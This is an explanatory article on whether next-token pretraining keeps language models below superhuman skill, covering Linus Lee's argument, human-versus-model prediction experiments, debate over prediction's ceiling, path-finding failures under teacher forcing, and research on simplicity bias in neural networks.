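# Why next-token pretraining alone does not yield superhuman skill, and what optimising for a skill directly changes

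## What is next-token prediction, and what is claimed about it?

Next-token prediction is the task of estimating which token, or small piece of text, comes next, given the text so far. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on this task, using far more data than in any later stage. Most of that data is human-written text. In *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance* (January 2023), the software engineer Linus Lee argues that such training leaves a model short of superhuman skill at most tasks other than prediction itself, and that training on a direct measure of a skill removes this shortfall.

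### Tokens and the loss

A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 for gpt-oss, a more recent OpenAI model.

At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that opens "So long and thanks for", where an imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

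Training lowers a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. The loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.25 on the true token gives a loss of 1.39 nats, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. In the textbook's example, the loss would be 0.82 nats if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, $e^L$. A loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, which means that the model's uncertainty is on average that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

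The formula does not depend on whether the text is true, funny or well argued. If half the people who write out a calculation make the same mistake, the model gets its lowest loss by giving that mistake a probability of 0.5.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large text collection. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a recent run of about 12.5 trillion tokens from general, technical, multilingual and reasoning-oriented sources. A typical English-speaking child encounters far less language, no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, according to Oh and Linzen's *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026).

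A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, which makes it awkward as an assistant, but it has learned a great deal in pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model needs some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is" and a fact about literature to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that the training objective does not determine what happens inside the trained network, just as people are a product of selection for reproduction but do not think about reproduction while doing sums.

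Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for all training that follows pretraining, the large-scale prediction stage on mainly web data. Post-training often begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses. This is still imitation, since the model gets no signal about whether the behaviour it learns to reproduce succeeded. For Olmo 3, an open model family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training used less than one hundredth as much text as pretraining. Researchers who want to study prediction on its own choose the model version carefully. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), for instance, uses the base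 version of a small Olmo 2 model and leaves out the version with further training.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a score for it, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Unlike imitation, this requires only a way to score the attempts, not an example of the right output.

The score can come from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons ("this summary is better than that one") to predict which output people would prefer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. The whole procedure is usually called RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

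A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks each attempt. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, runs tests on code, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker. No human has to judge the attempts, although people still have to write the problems and tests.

In self-play, the model trains on games it plays against copies of itself, or on tasks it generates for them. A chess program can play both sides of a game and learn from who won. Its opponent improves as it does, so the games stay difficult, and it isn't limited to games that people have recorded.

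### Lee's argument

Lee's note is only a few paragraphs long, and its argument has four steps:

1. Large networks easily become superhuman at a task when developers explicitly optimise them for it. Lee's instances are image classifiers, which he rates as human-level or better, and next-token prediction, at which he thinks even medium-size language models are beyond question superhuman.
2. Developers do not explicitly optimise language models for being funny, for reasoning like a mathematician or for programming better. The models learn these skills only because, and so only as far as, the skills help with predicting the next token.
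3. Networks are "lazy learners", in Lee's phrase, and learn all of the easy things before any of the hard things. (Researchers study a tendency of this sort as simplicity bias.)
4. Once a model is near human level at a task, and developers have a reward model or some other signal for what better performance looks like, training on that signal quickly carries the model past people. The signal may come from human feedback or from self-play.

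Lee argues that next-token prediction pushes a model to learn some humour and mathematics, because jokes and equations occur in its training text, but that the model learns the hard parts last and training may end before it reaches them. Lee's proposed remedy requires a model that is already near human level. Pretraining gets the model to that level, so the proposal still depends on it.

Lee cites RLHF and task vectors as evidence for the remedy. A task vector is the difference between a network's weights before and after training on one task, and researchers can add it to the weights to strengthen that ability. Lee also cites OpenAI's original RLHF paper, writing that its models matched and outperformed humans. He says a model with an ordinary supervised or self-supervised objective "cannot accomplish" this.

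That "cannot" is stronger than the rest of the note requires. If networks learn easy things first, imitation will usually stop short of the hardest skills, but it might get further with more data, a larger network or a longer training run. The claim that a model trained by imitation can never surpass the people it imitates would need an argument about the objective itself, not the order of learning. A single model that surpassed its sources by imitation alone would refute that claim, but not the weaker claim that imitation usually stops short.

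Lee closed by saying he suspected that superhuman reasoning, search and reading comprehension would bootstrap themselves from existing language models during 2023.

### People against models at prediction

Language models are said to be superhuman at next-token prediction, even though in 2022 the same models wrote worse prose than most adults. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this claim in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* by having people do the same task in two online games. The games used passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text.

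The first game measured top-1 accuracy, which is how often the token the predictor ranked most likely was the one that came next. A player saw the start of a passage, typed a guess at the next token, saw the true one, and went on to the next. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses, for $30 an hour. Some were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory, and the others were members of a Facebook group. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, scored higher than every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

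Top-1 accuracy ignores most of what a language model learns, because the loss depends on the whole distribution. Perplexity is the fairer measure, but nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each token. Shlegeris and colleagues got around this by asking for ratios. In the second game a player saw a prompt $c$ and two candidate tokens, one of them the true next token $y$ and the other a token $x$ that GPT-2-small had produced, and stated how likely each was to be the true one. The answer gives an estimate of $r(x,y\mid c) = h(x\mid c)/h(y\mid c)$, where $h$ stands for the human's probabilities. Since the probabilities of all tokens sum to one,

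$$\frac{1}{h(y\mid c)} = \sum_{x}\frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i,y\mid c)}{g(x_i\mid c)}$$

where the $x_i$ are $n$ draws from GPT-2-small and $g$ is the probability which that model gives them. A handful of comparisons can then stand in for the full list, on the assumption that all players share the same underlying probabilities. Fifty-four people took part and made 1,640 comparisons across 120 pairs of prompt and true token. Their estimated perplexity came out worse than that of GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

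These numbers have several weaknesses. The players did not know how GPT-2 cuts text into tokens, and when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words (62% of them), the gap in top-1 accuracy shrank considerably. They could not tell whether unfamiliar tokens or some other effect of the filter caused this. In the second game, players could choose only among eleven percentages, some found the scoring hard to follow, and the measure heavily penalises poor calibration, so the estimate may make people look worse than they are. However, with about ten samples per prompt, the method underestimates perplexity for people and models alike, which makes people look better than they are.

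Peer review also led Shlegeris and colleagues to weaken their claim about calibrated comparisons. They first claimed that people did worse than a two-layer toy model, but they now claim only that people do worse than GPT-2-small. Even that gap is probably smaller than it looks, because of the problems with tokens. The comparison with GPT-3 is much more reliable, because a difference of 27 percentage points is large enough to hold up despite several of these problems at once.

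The models in the contest date from 2019 to 2021. By 2026, Oh and Linzen treat the models' advantage over average readers as established. This advantage is a problem for them because they want models that predict as people do. They compare the models' probabilities with reading times, which rise when a word surprises the reader. Up to a point, models that predicted better also matched reading times better. In studies from around 2022 onward, the relation reversed, and the strongest predictors underestimated how much words surprised readers. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the quantity of training text, the models' long-term memory for it, and their near-perfect short-term memory for the passage at hand. For example, a model that has stored Elvis Presley's birthplace gives "Tupelo" a high probability where many readers would not expect it.

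That comparison measures human performance indirectly. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) instead uses answers from people who were asked to supply the next word. It finds that larger models match the spread of those answers better than smaller ones, but still not well. This finding doesn't test Lee's claim, which depends on whether models are right more often than people, not on how closely they match people's guesses.

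The experiment therefore supports only the first step of his argument. Developers optimise language models for next-token prediction, and the models became better at it than the people who tried. That is one instance of the rule that networks excel at what they are optimised for. It does not show the order in which networks learn other skills, or what happens when a reward for such a skill becomes available.

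It does show that prediction and performance can differ widely. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the gap to capacity. A model that imitates text must make room for every feature that could help it guess the next token, including many that no reader would notice, whereas a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue. They suspect that prediction trains a useful model much less efficiently per bit of data than other tasks would, and that it is still the better choice because the data is so cheap. Lee's explanation is instead that the hard skills are learned late. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, training on the skill itself should help.

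### Three bars for "superhuman"

The contest does not settle which humans a model must beat to count as superhuman. Shlegeris and colleagues recruited coworkers and paid volunteers, who had a few hours of practice at most. When people call a chess program superhuman, they are comparing it with players who practised for years and beat many others. Next-token prediction has no such players. The researchers think it very unlikely that even the best humans could beat models much larger than the small ones in their test, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

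Writers on AI use "superhuman" for at least three levels of skill. Suppose a network learns chess only from the recorded games of ordinary club players. If it plays about as well as they do, it is already better than typical people, most of whom hardly play. If it consistently beats the club players, it is better than the people whose games it learned from. This is a more interesting result, because the network has learned something from the games that the players did not use in their own play. It might still lose every game to a grandmaster. It is better than the best specialists only if it beats the strongest grandmasters, and "superhuman" without qualification should refer to this level.

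A model could outperform the people who produced its training data, or it could outperform the best specialists, and the gap between these two standards depends on the data. For a network that learns from grandmasters' games, the standards are nearly the same. Web text comes from people of every level, from research mathematicians to schoolchildren guessing at their homework, so "better than the authors" is vague for a language model unless we specify which authors.

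In his note, Lee switches between these standards without saying so. The published test of his prediction example compares models with fairly typical people, and he does not specify which humans the RLHF models outperformed. But reasoning like a mathematician is a specialist's skill, and a model could be far better at it than typical people even if mathematicians could learn nothing from the model.

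## Does predicting human text have a human ceiling in principle?

Lee's "cannot" would follow if predicting human text required no more than human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that it can require more, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He disputed the common assumption that, because humans wrote the text, a model that predicts it perfectly can do what those humans could do and nothing more.

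### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the line "8051, 83, 97" could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8051 first, and has to factorise it before it can give 83 a high probability. A computer can multiply primes of several hundred digits in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage this for large primes, but he argues that a model that could would get a lower loss, so the objective still rewards improvement well beyond what the person who wrote the list could do.

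More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to foresee. An essayist can spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict with one pass through its layers per token. Predicting human error is also hard, because it requires working out which mistakes a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who performs a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

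Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a different argument when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. He suggested asking a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person might not exist, but Sutskever thought the model could extrapolate from ordinary people, because predicting their words well requires understanding the thoughts and feelings behind them. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

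This argument is less secure than the one from the list of primes. Pretraining corrects a model that gets the factors wrong, because the list contains the right ones, but it can't correct a bad extrapolation to Sutskever's imaginary person, because no training text contains that person's words. Whether the extrapolation is any good depends on how networks generalise, which we can only find out by experiment.

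### What the difficulty of the task leaves open

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied under Yudkowsky's post that he agreed with its conclusion but not with one of the steps, the claim that GPT's task is harder than "being an actual human". Kulveit answered that human brains also predict, in their case what reaches the senses, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, the physicists who analysed collision data in the search for the Higgs boson needed a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. In his view, people and GPT differ in the data they receive and the limits of their computing machinery.

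Kulveit also argued that we can infer very little about what a given model will learn from the difficulty of its task. People who try to predict winning lottery numbers would gain a lot by succeeding, but they don't succeed. A model has limited capacity, and training will use it where a given amount lowers the loss most. Learning to factorise large numbers would be a poor use of that capacity, because it would improve predictions on only a few strange web pages.

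Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, made a similar point in another comment there. He argued that a model can keep improving at prediction almost indefinitely and that GPT is nowhere near the limit, so he didn't find it very meaningful to talk about how hard the task is. He compared it to a version of rock paper scissors in which you get an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a program trained on this game that wins a third of the time has learned nothing impressive.

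Christiano also asked how a model would reach its predictions, which can't be determined from the loss. A model could directly predict how a news story will turn out, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step, and use that person's conclusion. The second method gets its ability from copying useful steps of human reasoning. Christiano expected it to work better for most economically relevant tasks, and expected AI to transform the world well before models predicted so well that they no longer needed the human steps.

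The fairly narrow claim that survives these replies is that the prediction objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* phrased it this way, Yudkowsky affirmed that this was what he meant, and neither Kulveit nor Christiano disputes it. A later review on the same page called the question academic by 2024, since developers were already adding synthetic data, RLHF and other training. The question still matters for Lee's argument because the answer determines what the added training has to supply.

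The AI researcher Beren Millidge raised a separate problem in August 2025. Pretraining makes a model's output resemble the distribution of text on the internet, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. Suppose a model had worked out how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If prompted with "The solution to alignment is:", it should still continue with something about the problem being unsolved, because that is what people write. Presenting the prompt as an excerpt from a 2050 textbook doesn't help much, since such text on today's internet mostly comes from people discussing prompts or from eccentric forums. Millidge also doubts that text always determines the facts behind it. Many explanations may fit the same noisy record equally well, in which case even perfect inference would leave the model uncertain. Scientists settle such cases by running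 experiments, which a model limited to a fixed collection of text cannot do.

### What a perfect predictor would output

These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they are answering different questions. Yudkowsky mostly asks how capable a perfect predictor would have to be. Kulveit and Christiano ask how close a finite training run gets to that. Millidge is mainly concerned with the text sampled from the predictor, which can be much less impressive than what the predictor has computed.

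In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every chess game played by humans and none played by computers. It would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, but it would be learning to play like a human, and titotal thought the chess program Stockfish would crush it.

Take a position where a certain player has two plausible moves, a sound one and a blunder, and blunders 30% of the time. If the model gives the blunder probability $q$, its average loss on this move is

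$$L(q) = -0.3\ln q - 0.7\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.3$, where it is 0.61 nats. A model that gave the blunder a probability of only 1% would play better, but its loss would be 1.39 nats. Training therefore pushes the model away from playing well and towards $q = 0.3$. A program that samples moves from the perfect predictor blunders here 30% of the time, just as the player does.

The perfect predictor may nonetheless have computed which move is better. It might even need to, since a good way to estimate how often the player finds the sound move is to work out which move that is and how hard it is to spot. So the model can represent more skill than its samples show. (Always taking the likeliest move would avoid this particular blunder, and a prompt that describes a stronger player might help too.)

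The list of primes is an exception to Millidge's claim that the distribution contains nothing superhuman. The text there always gives the correct factors, so a perfect predictor would give them a probability close to 1, and sampling from it would factorise numbers that no person could. Perfect prediction would also produce superhuman output wherever people wrote down an answer that they reached by an easier route or that events supplied. If the text instead records people's attempts at something, as jokes, arguments and chess moves mostly do, a perfect predictor would reproduce their rate of success. Published proofs lie somewhere in between, because mathematicians have usually removed the failed attempts and many of the errors.

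### How correct text can fail to teach planning

All this assumes a perfect predictor. In principle, a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Critics often reply that small errors add up. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer contains a mistake more than 86% of the time. But they still assume that training produces a model that is nearly right at each step. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed that training can fail to produce such a model even on a simple task.

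The task is to find a path through a graph shaped like a star, with several separate arms leading out from a central node. Suppose the centre is node 7 and there are two arms:

- 7 → 55 → 21 → 68 → 30
- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3 → 91

The prompt lists the eight connections in random order, then names 7 as the start and 30 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 55, 21, 68, 30. The easy way to find it is to work backwards. Only 68 leads to 30, only 21 leads to 68, and so on back to 7. The model then just has to reverse the sequence it found.

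In ordinary next-token training, however, the model receives the correct answer so far at each step, a practice called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 21, the text already contains 55, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 55. It can predict 68 and then 30 the same way, so it never has to consider the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

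The shortcut doesn't work for the first step out of the centre, because 7 leads to both 55 and 12, so the model has to look ahead. But by this point in training, the shortcut already fits the later nodes, so they no longer provide useful training signal. The model has to discover the whole backward search from a single token, and a search with one wrong step does no better than chance. If there are 10 candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the path.

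They trained three models on 200,000 examples per graph type, with new node numbers each time, so that memorising particular paths wouldn't help. Two were transformers, the architecture behind most language models: a small one trained from scratch and the pretrained GPT-2 Large. The third used a different architecture called Mamba. On graphs with two, five or ten arms, all three fitted the training data but chose among the arms roughly at random on new graphs of the same shape. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-2 Large on graphs with arms of four nodes:

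| Training method | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of arm | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Path written in reverse | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Correct prefix hidden | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |

The other rows help show why ordinary training fails. When the model had to predict only the first node, it still did no better than chance, so that step is hard even without the shortcut. Writing the path backwards made the task easy, so the network can learn and carry out the necessary lookups. In the last row, dummy tokens replaced the earlier tokens of the correct answer, which removed the shortcut, and GPT-2 Large learned to plan on all but the largest of these graphs. But this method failed on two-arm graphs with much longer arms, and the models trained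 from scratch almost never learned anything from it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also gave the models the first node of a randomly chosen arm, which might not lead to the goal. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, as they would if they were using the shortcut.

How far this extends to real text is uncertain. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction has the same structure, because a novelist has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict it later explains, but they did not test this or try very large models. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) cites evidence that models trained only on next tokens form internal representations of units longer than a token, and concludes that they plan ahead to some extent.

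### Later work on the path-finding task

Several groups have since confirmed the failure and found ways around it. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), next-token training failed on a small two-arm graph, while training the model to predict several future tokens at once succeeded. However, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that multi-token prediction failed on a five-arm graph, where training on the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state, which worked on every graph tested. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), models that fill in masked tokens in varying orders came close to perfect accuracy on a five-arm graph, although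 some runs never found the solution.

These methods all train on the same recorded answers, and none needs a reward for success. The failure is therefore evidence against one way of imitating, and doesn't show that a model must practise the task and receive a score to learn it.

Next-token training can succeed on the task if the graph is in the model's weights instead of the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the individual connections of one fixed graph with up to 50,000 nodes. They then used three quarters of the arms to train the models to name the first node on the path to a given endpoint. On the remaining arms, the models reached up to 100% accuracy. While memorising the connections, the models had placed the nodes of each arm close together in their internal representations,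 so finding the right arm took one comparison instead of a long backward search. The researchers could not fully explain why this arrangement arises.

Larger models do better when the graph is in the prompt, but not by much. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked models for the first node only, with no written reasoning, and trained each model on arms of a single length. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead and failed at four, the shortest length in Bachmann and Nagarajan's main experiments. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are thousands of times larger, reached five. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt.

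Finding the method seems to be harder than using it. Models that learned on shorter arms could handle arms of up to eight steps, even though training directly on arms of six or more steps failed. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. In their own experiments, models whose training examples spelled out the backward search solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Pretraining text can teach a search in this way only if its writers included the steps, and finished human writing often leaves them out.

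## Do neural networks learn simple patterns first?

The third step of Lee's argument is that networks are lazy learners, which learn all the easy things before any of the hard ones. Researchers had studied this tendency, called simplicity bias, for years before his note, mostly in small networks and image classifiers. Their results support a version of the claim, but the papers use "easy" in different senses.

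### A case with an exact solution

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with nothing nonlinear in between. It can only represent linear functions, however many layers it has, but it learns in a nonlinear way because the effect of changing one layer's weights depends on the weights in the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the whole course of training for networks with one hidden layer.

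They split the relation between inputs and outputs in the training data into separate patterns. In data about living things, one pattern might be that animals move and plants don't, and another might be that some birds sing. Each pattern has a strength $s$, which is larger if the pattern occurs in more examples or has a bigger effect on the output. Let $a$ be the strength that the network has learned so far. This is the product of two weights, one leading into the hidden layer and one leading out of it. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the patterns don't interfere with one another and the two weights start out equal, then gradient descent on the squared error gives

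$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor $s-a$ is the part of the pattern that the network still lacks. The factor $a$ appears because the gradient for each weight contains the other weight, so a pattern that the network barely represents also grows very slowly. Starting from a small value $a_0$, the network has learned half of the pattern at time

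$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, the network learns half of a strong pattern ($s = 2$) in $(\tau/4)\ln 1999$, or about $1.9\tau$. It takes $(\tau/0.4)\ln 199$, or about $13.2\tau$, to learn half of a weak one ($s = 0.2$). At $1.9\tau$, it has learned only about 1% of the weak pattern.

These times produce a loss curve with plateaus and drops. The network goes from 10% to 90% of the strong pattern between about $1.4\tau$ and $2.4\tau$, and makes the same progress on the weak pattern between about $7.7\tau$ and $18.7\tau$. From $2.4\tau$ to $7.7\tau$ the loss hardly changes, although the weak pattern is growing exponentially from its tiny starting value. The second drop is about a hundred times smaller than the first, because the loss depends on the square of the strength not yet learned. Someone looking at the loss at $5\tau$ could conclude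 that training had finished.

The network learns some patterns before others because it has two layers of weights. With one layer, the equation would be $\tau\,da/dt = s-a$, and a network starting from zero would be halfway through learning every pattern at the same time, about $0.7\tau$.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 output features drawn from a branching tree of categories. The formula was a good approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and a reasonable one for a nonlinear network with the same number of layers, but they warned that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

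### Other architectures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended this picture to several kinds of network in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if a network can express it with few units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that the network slides across an image) or attention heads.

A wide network can always behave like a narrower one, for example by keeping its extra units at zero. The best solution for a one-unit network is therefore also a point where the wide network's gradient is zero. It is usually a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in some directions. Under the right conditions, training slows near this saddle and the loss plateaus. Training then leaves along a path on which the network behaves as if it had one more unit, and the loss drops until training nears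 the next saddle. Each repetition adds one or a few units to the solution.

Units join one at a time for different reasons in different architectures. In linear networks, the strongest remaining pattern outgrows the others. In a simplified form of attention, a head that starts out slightly larger than the rest grows much faster, so small differences in the random starting weights determine the order. Zhang and colleagues checked this by making all the patterns equally strong. The linear network then learned them all in a single drop in loss after its initial plateau, while the attention model still learned in stages.

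Networks don't necessarily learn in stages. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, and so does adding heads to the attention model. Two-layer networks with the tanh activation function probably don't follow the pattern in general. Theorists use "lazy learning" for a regime in which the weights barely move from their starting values and the loss usually falls smoothly. This is nearly the opposite of the stages that Lee's phrase suggests.

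The analysis of saddles covers deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues worked out how training moves between saddles only for two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) showed in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the best route away from the initial saddle biases the later layers towards a single dominant direction. This result covers only the start of training, so the theory doesn't yet predict the order in which a large transformer will learn things.

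### What image classifiers learn early

Experiments on ordinary image classifiers do not depend on these assumptions. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of adjusting a network's weights after each small batch of examples.) In one task, the network had to distinguish the first five classes from the last five in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

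A network and a linear classifier might both be right 70% of the time but on different images, so comparing accuracies isn't enough. Nakkiran and colleagues instead measured

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L)$$

Here $I(F;Y)$ is the information the network's answer $F$ gives about the true label $Y$, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is the information it still gives to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer $L$. If the network has learned nothing beyond the linear classifier, $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is zero and $\mu$ equals $I(F;Y)$.

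When the network had just caught up with the linear classifier, $\mu$ was 80% of $I(F;Y)$. For an imaginary classifier that was equally informative but made its errors at random, the figure was 31%. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because this task has no single best linear classifier and the researchers chose the one that fitted the network best at that moment. Still, it is surprising that any linear classifier accounted for so much of what a deep network had learned.

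As training went on, the network's accuracy rose, but the part explained by the linear classifier stayed about the same. The network had kept the simple solution and added to it. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared an 18-layer network with smaller networks of two, four and six layers. Each small network explained the large one's performance up to a point in training, after which the large one did better. These phases overlapped more than the linear phase did. The six-layer network explained 72% of the large network's performance at that point, against 40% for a classifier of equal accuracy that made its errors at random.

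In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images to test whether networks learn simpler statistics first. The simplest statistics of a class are the average values of its pixels, followed by the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together. They changed photographs of one class just enough for these statistics to match those of another. An edited aeroplane might then have the averages and covariances of the bird class but keep its outline.

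If a network relies on the simple statistics, it should call this picture a bird. Early in training, all the networks chose the borrowed class more often than the 10% expected by chance. ConvNeXt, one of the designs, did so for more than 40% of the images after about 1,000 of its 65,000 training steps. Belrose and colleagues also generated images that had the right simple statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images with only the right pixel-by-pixel statistics than on images that also had the right covariances. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy on the artificial images was often below chance.

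This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that networks keep what they learn early. Their networks kept classifying the same real photographs correctly, but in real photographs the simple and complex cues indicate the same label. Belrose and colleagues used images in which the cues indicated different labels, and networks later in training classified them by the complex cues.

Network size made very little difference to these curves. Belrose and colleagues found that language models also rely on simple statistics early in training, which for these models are the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences.

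### Patterns that networks never learn

The networks in these experiments eventually learned harder patterns, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes datasets on which networks did not. In one dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. For one of the numbers, a single cut-off separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to classify every example correctly.

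After training, the researchers shuffled the simple number between examples so that it no longer carried any information. The networks then did no better than chance. Shuffling all the complex numbers had no effect. Even with 249 complex numbers and one simple one, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple one. The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

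Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature imperfect, adding noise until it could give the right answer only 95% of the time, and paired it with seven-band features that were always right. The networks still used only the noisy feature, and scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers removed the noisy feature, the same networks learned the seven-band features from the same number of examples and scored 100%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings did not fix the problem.

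The networks got at least 98% of their training examples right, so they had probably memorised many of those on which the simple feature failed, leaving little error from which to learn the bands. Similarly, the shortcut on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graphs left too little signal for learning to plan. However, Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to produce this kind of conflict, and only conjecture that it is common in real data.

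An account based on data compression suggests when a network will switch to the harder feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ examples in as few bits as possible. The sender first has to describe a model, at a cost of $L$ bits, and then correct its predictions, at an average cost of $D$ bits per example. The total is $L + ND$. A complex feature costs more to describe but saves bits on every example, so it is worth using when

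$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

If the complex feature requires an extra 2,000 bits and saves 0.1 bits per example, the savings offset the extra bits after 20,000 examples, or after 200,000 if it saves only 0.01 bits per example.

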